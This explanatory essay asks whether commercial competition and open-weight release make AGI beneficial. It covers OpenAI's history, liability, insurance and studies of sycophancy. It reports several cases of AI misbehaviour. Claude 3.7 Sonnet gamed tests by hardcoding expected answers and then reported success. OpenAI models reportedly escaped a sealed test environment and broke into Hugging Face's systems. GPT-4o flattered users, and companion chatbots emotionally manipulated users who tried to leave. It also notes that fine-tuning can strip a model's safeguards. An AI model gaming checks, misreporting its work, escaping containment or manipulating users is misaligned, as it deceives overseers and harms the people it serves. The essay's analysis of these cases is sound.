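# Commercial incentives, open-source AI and who benefits from AGI

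## What is the disagreement about, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it slightly differently in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the organisations trying to build AGI are companies, which fund the work by selling AI services or by raising money from investors who expect much higher sales in the future. People disagree about whether this is a good way to develop AGI, and about whether the companies should publish their models.

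One claim is that firms competing for customers will develop AGI in ways that benefit people, because a firm with disappointing products loses business to its rivals. The other is that publishing AI models for anyone to download gives people broad access and keeps power from concentrating in a few firms or governments.

The claim about publishing is often used to address a weakness in the claim about markets. Even if competition produces excellent AI for customers, it may leave a handful of sellers in control of something everyone else depends on. Those sellers could raise prices, refuse service or use their position to gain political influence. Downloadable models would give people an alternative. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that open release lowers the barriers to entry and so works against concentration. Some of them work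 at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases such models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models would also make it harder for the state to interfere with access to information. There are financial interests on every side of this debate. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that models run on, signed a July 2026 letter defending downloadable models, while Anthropic, which sells access to models it does not release for download, did not, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

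A person can hold one of these claims without the other. Someone who trusts the market may still think open release is reckless. OpenAI began with roughly the opposite view, distrusting the market and wanting everything published.

### Four meanings of "beneficial"

An AI product can be "beneficial" in the sense that it is good for the person who pays for it. For example, it drafts a contract or finds a bug, and the customer comes back. This sense of the word is the closest to an ordinary sale, and an argument from competition starts from it.

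The product can also help or harm people who took no part in the sale. Economists call such an effect an externality, and the product's price doesn't reflect it. For example, when a household burns logs in a wood stove, the smoke may drift next door and make a neighbour cough, but neither the household nor the merchant who sold the logs pays for that harm. Similarly, a shopkeeper might buy an AI tool that writes convincing fake reviews. The tool does what the shopkeeper wanted, but it harms shoppers who trust the reviews. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a scientist uses a paid model to find a drug that cures patients who never bought anything from the AI company.

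A third meaning concerns how widely people share the gains. AI could serve its customers well and harm no one else while nearly all the income from it went to the owners of one firm. Power can also become concentrated, but that requires a different remedy, because a government can tax a rich company and distribute the money to everyone without reducing the company's control over the technology.

Finally, "beneficial" can mean free of catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes its makers' control. A catastrophe is an extreme externality, because most of its victims would not have bought the product. People treat it separately because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards, and because companies usually improve a product by selling it and fixing what goes wrong, which doesn't work if the first serious fault leaves no chance to fix it.

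All four meanings appear in *Our principles*, a statement of aims by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026). Altman wants users to have wide autonomy, promises to avoid "corrosive societal effects", hopes for universal prosperity and dispersed power, and names new pathogens as a danger that society must prepare for. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has good reason to present these aims as compatible. Even so, he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of its users' empowerment for resilience, meaning society's defences against AI's risks. A claim that markets or open models "benefit people" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another.

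### From a closed service to an open-source model

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with a large store of other numbers, called weights, and gives a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions fit the training text. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters (the technical name for these adjustable numbers) and learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Once training ends, the weights and a comparatively short program are enough to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, although the largest models still need a lot of hardware to run.

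A closed model's weights stay on its owner's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the extreme case as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. The hidden part may include filters and several models, so an outsider cannot tell what produced a given answer. A user can ask questions and read the replies, but the owner can change the model or close the user's account at any time.

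Many owners also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send questions to the model. The customer can then build a product on top of the model, but the owner keeps the weights and still decides who may use them and for what.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can run it without an internet connection, keep private data on their own hardware, see the full set of probabilities from which the model picks each word, and share modified copies. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later, but cannot close one that people have already downloaded. The weights do not come with the training data or the full training code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch or properly check what went into it.

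The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, counts an AI model as open source only if it comes with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose, so a licence that forbids certain uses disqualifies a model even if the download is free. Some people still dispute the data requirement because they want the data itself rather than a description of it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for models that come with the data too, such as OLMo from the American research institute Ai2, and classes DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 2 as open-weight.

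Companies and newspapers often call all downloadable models "open source", which hides the difference between being able to use a model and being able to remake it. Finer scales exist. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can touch, through staged release, to fully open ones. (Solaiman wrote this at Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting downloadable models.)

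Fine-tuning, one of three techniques that recur in the dispute, means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust its weights for a particular task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives a simple example, in which GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews and then wrote new ones for a given star rating and type of product. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training.

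Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, filters check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. The owner of a closed model runs and oversees all three. When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the trained refusals are certain to come with it, and the new holder can remove them by fine-tuning. This can even happen by accident, since Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

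Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to imitate them. This requires only the answers, so it also works on a closed model, through the same service that any customer uses. Keeping the weights secret therefore only partly protects a company's model from copying.

### How the question arose

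OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) gave the laboratory's freedom from "financial obligations" as a reason to expect good results. OpenAI aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders, in other words, doubted that profit would steer AI well and put their hopes in sharing. They also made safety a limit on how widely AI should be shared. It should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

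Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, even AI beyond human intelligence. Levy asked whether this would also help someone who wanted to do harm. Altman answered that many people using many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, and that a single overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it was the worse danger.

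Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an objection to sharing AI research openly. If a developer who would spend years testing an AI before switching it on publishes each advance, a careless developer can download it and run it at once. The least careful developer then determines how soon a new AI is used. Alexander's argument depends on AI jumping quickly from modest to superhuman ability (a "hard takeoff") and being difficult to control. Alexander granted that if progress were slow and control easy, sharing would stop anyone from gaining too much power through sole possession of AI. But Alexander thought such a monopoly was a much smaller danger than careless use, partly because governments and rival firms had dealt with would-be monopolists before.

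The post reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of Google's competing AI laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprints the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of the objection and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become "less open" as it came nearer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that in the meantime sharing was the right policy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup." Less than a month after their public promise, the founders were privately content with a much narrower one. Musk later founded a rival company and sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and OpenAI (2024)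 published the email in its defence. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its word, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed a middle course between complete secrecy and complete openness, with separate decisions for separate parts of the work. A developer might publish the code that specifies an AI's goal, so that the public could judge that goal, but withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised a different worry, that OpenAI was helping to create more close competitors to DeepMind by sharing its results, and that some of them might care less about safety.

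OpenAI's 2018 Charter moved towards the sceptics' position. It said that the company still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that the company's tax filing for 2018 dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities", which had appeared in the 2016 and 2017 filings. The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it withheld the weights, training code and data, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion of publishing norms. Critics of the decision, unlike Alexander, wanted more openness. The Electronic Frontier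 Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that the decision "endangers the open publication norms" of the field (quoted by ACM SIGAI).

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Altman has since called the original worry "misplaced". But he was talking about a model that is weak by today's standards, and OpenAI admitted in 2019 that it could not know of every threat.

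OpenAI still continued its retreat from openness. By 2023 it had a profit-making arm and a large investment from Microsoft, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the new model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever said of the early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and gave the danger of powerful AI as the reason. But Sutskever also admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*).

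Two years later, Altman took another view, saying in an online discussion that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (excerpted in Willison 2025). Altman added that not everyone at the company agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. The larger performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the smaller models OpenAI was then selling, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The company did not release the weights of its strongest models.

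## Why would the pursuit of profit produce AI that benefits people?

The case for profit is that a company that has to earn its customers' money soon finds out when its product is bad, and loses income until it fixes the problem. This gives the company a reason to improve its product even if nobody there is generous. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, expected to do better work without shareholders to satisfy.

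The simplest argument is that companies lose customers when their AI doesn't serve them well. Someone who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot can cancel, and a business that uses a model through an API can often switch its software to a rival's model. Both can try two models on the same job before choosing one.

Reliability also becomes more valuable as AI takes on longer jobs. Suppose an AI system gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, and an error at any step can spoil the result. If the errors are independent, it completes only 36% of its tasks correctly. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Customers will pay a lot for that difference because it affects how closely an employee has to check the work. Some of the research that improves reliability is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that ignores instructions or leaks a client's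 personal details is a worse product, so companies profit from preventing this. Other alignment research has no such market. For example, methods for detecting a hidden aim that a model has not yet acted on bring in little revenue now, and developing them takes staff and computing time that could be used to make the model faster or cheaper.

A firm that hopes to sell to the same customers for years also has a reputation to protect. If it cuts a corner and people find out, it may lose sales of its other products, even sound ones. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large business customers. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, thinks the market will reward safe AI because "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Amodei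 has an obvious interest in customers believing this. Businesses that ask for a safe model may also mainly want one that won't leak their files or embarrass them in front of clients. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has admitted that it is hard to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

Customers mostly leave a firm over harm to themselves, but lawsuits can also make it pay for some harm to people who never bought anything from it. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long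 conversations with ChatGPT.

Insurance turns the risk of a large bill into a yearly premium. An insurer can charge careless firms more, or refuse to cover them until they improve. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt its model codes as law. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. In AI, the insurer Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with a customer and pays out if the system does worse, so it has a financial interest in the quality of the model.

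### Andreessen on access and Barnett on values

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the profit motive will stop the owners of AI from keeping all the gains. He says the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible, and the largest possible market is everyone on Earth. Tesla, for example, planned from the start to use the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. AI companies were already offering free access to state-of-the-art models through Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, which Andreessen attributed to greed. He expected customers to get most of the value, rather than the companies.

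This requires competition, because a lone seller could keep its prices high. Andreessen therefore wanted governments to let large companies, start-ups and open-source projects build AI as fast as they could, without protecting any of them from the others. He thought even start-ups that failed would push large firms to do better. He expected big companies to use new safety rules to keep out rivals, and thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with misuse.

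Andreessen's argument is strong on price and access but much weaker on safety, as his own example of cars shows. Cheap cars reached a mass market, but competition to sell them did not settle who would compensate the people they hit. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, as CSIS recounts.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, is more concerned with how AI systems will behave. He expects AI to become more general gradually, with companies selling it throughout, and doubts that there will be a "first AGI" in any meaningful sense. Many people who worry about AGI assume otherwise. They think the first team to build it will give it the team's own values, so a great deal depends on whether that team is wise and unselfish. Barnett argues that a company whose AI has values that customers dislike will lose business to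 one that caters to them, and that both must obey the law. Market forces and regulation already shape commercial models such as GPT-4, so he expects them to shape later models too, with developers' personal values playing a fairly small part. If he is right, people should worry less about Sam Altman's character and more about the market and laws his company operates under.

The argument assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of giving an AI the values they choose. Barnett also concedes that the economics of training favour a few large firms, that a government could take over the work, and that developers could become rich enough to have unusual political power. He doesn't find these points decisive, but each weakens the customer's position. Today, companies cater to people because people have money, and most people earn theirs by working. If AGI does most of that work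 more cheaply, many customers may have less to spend, and firms may have less reason to please them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, apply similar reasoning to safety. Cars and planes became safer because their makers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, as OpenAI released models and patched the problems that appeared. The three have a financial interest in AI development continuing, because they run Mechanize, a start-up that develops virtual work environments for AI. The blogger Zvi discusses its launch in *You Better Mechanize*.

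### Coding assistants that faked passing tests

Coding assistants had a fault that illustrates this process. Programmers check code with automated tests, which run the code on some input and compare the result with an expected answer. AI developers also use these tests in training, rewarding the model when its code passes. But code can pass without working. If a test expects 12 when the input is 5, the model can write a line that returns 12 whenever the input is 5. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without achieving the purpose of the task.

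Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, tended to do this. Anthropic knew about it at the time, and the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report published with the model, discusses reward hacking. In a later Anthropic experiment, the model had to write a program that calculates integrals (areas under curves), and one of the four tests contained a deliberate mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that test, then wrote code that recognised all four test cases and returned the expected numbers, and reported that everything passed.

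For a customer this is an expensive fault, because the code looks finished and then breaks on real data. The customer is often a professional who can trace the cause and try a competing assistant the same afternoon. Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to fix the fault, and its report on the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes how it went about this. Anthropic improved the automatic monitors that look for such tricks during training, trained human reviewers to spot them, and changed the training tasks and rewards so that the tricks were less likely to pay. It then measured how often each model still used them:

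| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems that had tempted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged by a monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by extra tests hidden from the model | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, with no warning against faking | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction to report faulty tests | 80% | 19% | 7% |
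| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The instruction to report faulty tests did not usefully reduce faking in the older model, but greatly reduced it in the newer ones. On the integral task, Claude Opus 4 told the user which test was wrong. Without the instruction, both newer models still faked about half of the impossible tasks. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and the first two rows probably overstate the improvement, since Anthropic chose those problems because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had faked solutions to them.

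The market argument predicts this improvement, but it is an inference that customers helped bring it about. Anthropic's account of the repair covers the technical work and does not mention complaints from users. The prospect of complaints also did not stop the company from selling a model with a fault it had already found. The problem outlasted one round of repairs, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) still includes tests for reward hacking.

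### What the argument needs

Suppose a precaution costs a firm *C* a year and lowers the yearly probability of a failure by *p*. The failure would do damage *D* and cost the firm *L*. The precaution benefits people as a whole if *pD* is greater than *C*, but it is profitable for the firm only if *pL* is greater than *C*. Profit therefore leads to the right precautions only if *L* is close to *D*.

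If losing customers is the firm's only penalty, *L* is roughly *D* multiplied by three fractions: the share of the damage that buyers can see and trace to the product, the share that falls on them rather than on other people, and the share of affected buyers who can switch. The formula is crude, since losing a customer can cost a firm more or less than the harm the customer suffered. But because the fractions multiply, a low value for any one of them removes most of the incentive. If each is one half, the firm bears an eighth of the damage. All three were probably high in the case of the faked tests.

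Rare failures are hard for buyers to see. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a business that uses it 10,000 times a year has about a 1% chance of meeting the problem in that year, so its own experience will hardly help it tell this model from a safer one. The developer, with hundreds of millions of uses to look at, might know about the fault long before any customer does. Buyers can also miss a failure because it is hidden, as when an assistant writes code that passes every test but leaves an opening for hackers. By the time someone uses the opening, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the customer may never learn where the bad code came from. Users also like some faults they can see, such as flattery, and their choices may reward those faults.

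Barnett and colleagues would answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages before it becomes powerful enough to do irreparable damage, so developers can find and fix problems along the way. This is plausible for faults that show up early and often, but less convincing for faults that appear only in more capable models or in circumstances nobody has met yet.

Sometimes the damage falls on someone who isn't a customer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models with their safeguards switched off, the models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. CSIS points out that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage over it. Hugging Face asked for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had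 not agreed when CSIS wrote. A disaster that struck everyone at once would pose a further problem, because it would not send customers to a safer rival.

Customers can switch AI developers only if another one sells a suitable model. According to CSIS, large companies routinely accept contract terms from the leading AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few firms sell the most capable models.

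### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

Liability is supposed to raise *L* where customers cannot, but AI companies limit it by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. A small firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if the model's mistake put the firm out of business. Leading developers do promise to cover their customers against copyright claims. People outside the contract can sue regardless of the cap, but they may struggle to prove their case. In Britain, for instance, someone injured by an AI system must usually show that the company was negligent, and the industry has no settled standard of care.

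Even a victim who wins in court cannot collect more than the company has. Imagine an AI company with assets of $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society would gain from a precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and it saves money by leaving the risk in place. A richer company has more to lose and so more reason to be careful, but no company is rich enough to pay for the damage from a severe epidemic.

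Compulsory insurance could partly fix this problem. If the law required the imaginary company to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge at least $100 million a year for the risk, and the $20 million precaution would pay for itself. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as operators of nuclear power stations do. A legal minimum would also stop a careless firm from undercutting its rivals by going uninsured.

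The insurance now on offer is far smaller. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. In the imaginary case, that much cover would add only about $300,000 a year to the premium, far too little to justify the precaution. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Ordinary business insurers have been asking American state regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies, and more than 80% of the requests have been approved. CSIS sees this as a retreat that leaves AI users without cover or guidance. It may be overstating the change so far, since sources quoted in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* do not often see American insurers using the exclusions, and the London market has not followed. Some insurers are considering a more useful approach, pricing cover by how well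 a company controls its AI, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan.

Insurers have good reasons for caution, because a fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of businesses at once. They normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, so that many premiums pay for a few losses. When nuclear power raised a similar problem, the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government backs the operators' private insurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, but notes that the government knows where the country's hundred or so reactors are, while AI models run inside countless business systems. A government guarantee would help compensate victims, but it would do less to make companies careful, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses unless the government charged for the guarantee according to risk.

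Insurers must also be able to tell a careful company from a careless one, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed the ransomware business by reimbursing ransoms. To give AI insurers a basis for setting premiums, CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent inspectors. The inspectors would need access to models that are not on general sale. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted users because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers unable to evaluate the most capable models.

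## Do users' choices reward AI that is good for them?

Insurers and courts matter most when an AI product harms people who don't use it. Competition can more easily protect a company's own users, because they bear the harm themselves and can usually switch to another chatbot. The main doubt is whether they notice when an answer is bad for them.

Users' preferences can also change a chatbot's behaviour directly, long before anyone cancels a subscription, because companies ask people to rate answers and then train models on the ratings.

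### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI improves its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

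OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the checks before launch gave mixed results. Automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the new version.

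OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and had finished by the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

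OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. A few days later it said that users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had combined with several other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' reactions look good.

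So users first helped get the update released and then helped get it withdrawn. Someone rating a single answer sees a pleasant reply to their own question. The public complaints drew on many conversations, which probably made the pattern easier to recognise.

### Flattering advisers

There is evidence of a more general preference for flattery, although OpenAI may simply have mismanaged one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

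Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit poster in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%. The 47% excludes replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies took a side, so around one reply in ten explicitly endorsed a harmful act. Cheng and colleagues also counted endorsements in other ways, and still found that models endorsed users' actions more often than people did.

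They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

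In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, read an approving or critical reply, and wrote to the other person. In the letters Cheng and colleagues analysed, 75% of people who read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the approving one.

These experiments compared an adviser that took the participant's side with one that blamed the participant. They didn't include a balanced adviser, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. People might well prefer a tactful model that also mentions the other person's side, and a company could profit by offering one. The experiments also lasted only one session and recorded what participants said they intended to do, not what they did. Over several months, some might realize that the flattering adviser was making them lose friends. But this is hard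 to recognize, since a person who loses a friend after following bad advice can easily blame the friend.

### Models trained to win an audience

A company could also deliberately train a model to win people over. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, each compared two versions of every message and picked one. El and Zou trained each model on the versions that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original material for false claims and other harmful content.

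After training with the second method, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of contests against the untrained model's, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. One trained model's pitch advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The largest change was in Qwen's social-media posts, which won 57.5% of contests, while the share containing false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou tested, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

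Most of these rates are still low, and the pattern has exceptions. False information in Llama's social-media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, so false claims did not always make a message more successful. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. The training therefore made the pitches more appealing, but this may have been because the writing was livelier.

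The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against the facts. Users rating a chatbot have the same problem whenever they ask about something they don't already know.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. The companies that make them earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user wants to leave. They used GPT-4o to play the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each app.

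PolyBuzz replied with some form of emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It focuses on mental wellness, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The audit cannot show that anyone at the other five companies wrote or asked for these replies. A model could learn them from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations.

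To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

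| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm in the story | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
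| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people about six times as long as the neutral farewell and did not make them more inclined to quit. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint raised their curiosity but not their expected enjoyment. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

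Users would therefore punish companies for crude tactics such as pleas and threats, but not for hints, the most effective tactic. The companies do not seem to have tuned their apps very carefully, because roughly half of the manipulative replies in the audit were of kinds that made people want to leave. If companies learned through competition which replies drive customers away, they might drop the pleas and threats and use more hints. However, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they see the hint as manipulative, according to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), which summarises a later version of the research.

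### How the source of revenue changes the incentive

A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing directly from a longer conversation and pays for the extra computing. It wants the customer to renew, which favours useful answers, but people may also renew out of habit or attachment. Replika offers paid extras and carried no advertising at the time of the audit, yet it responded manipulatively to nearly a third of users' goodbyes. Chai, which carried advertising, responded that way less than half as often. Six apps are too few to say much about which kind of revenue is worse, but they do show that charging users doesn't guarantee good treatment.

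When a business buys AI, the buyer and the user are often different people. An employer that buys a coding assistant for its staff wants working code and gains little from a model that praises broken code. But a company can also buy a model to influence its own customers. De Freitas and colleagues built their experimental companion on GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary API, and a commercial app could do the same.

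Advertising creates two conflicts between a chatbot company and its users, because the company gains from holding users' attention and from steering them towards a purchase. If someone asks how to stop a door from squeaking, the best answer may be to rub candle wax on the hinge. That answer earns the company nothing, while an advertiser would pay for a click on an ad for lubricant.

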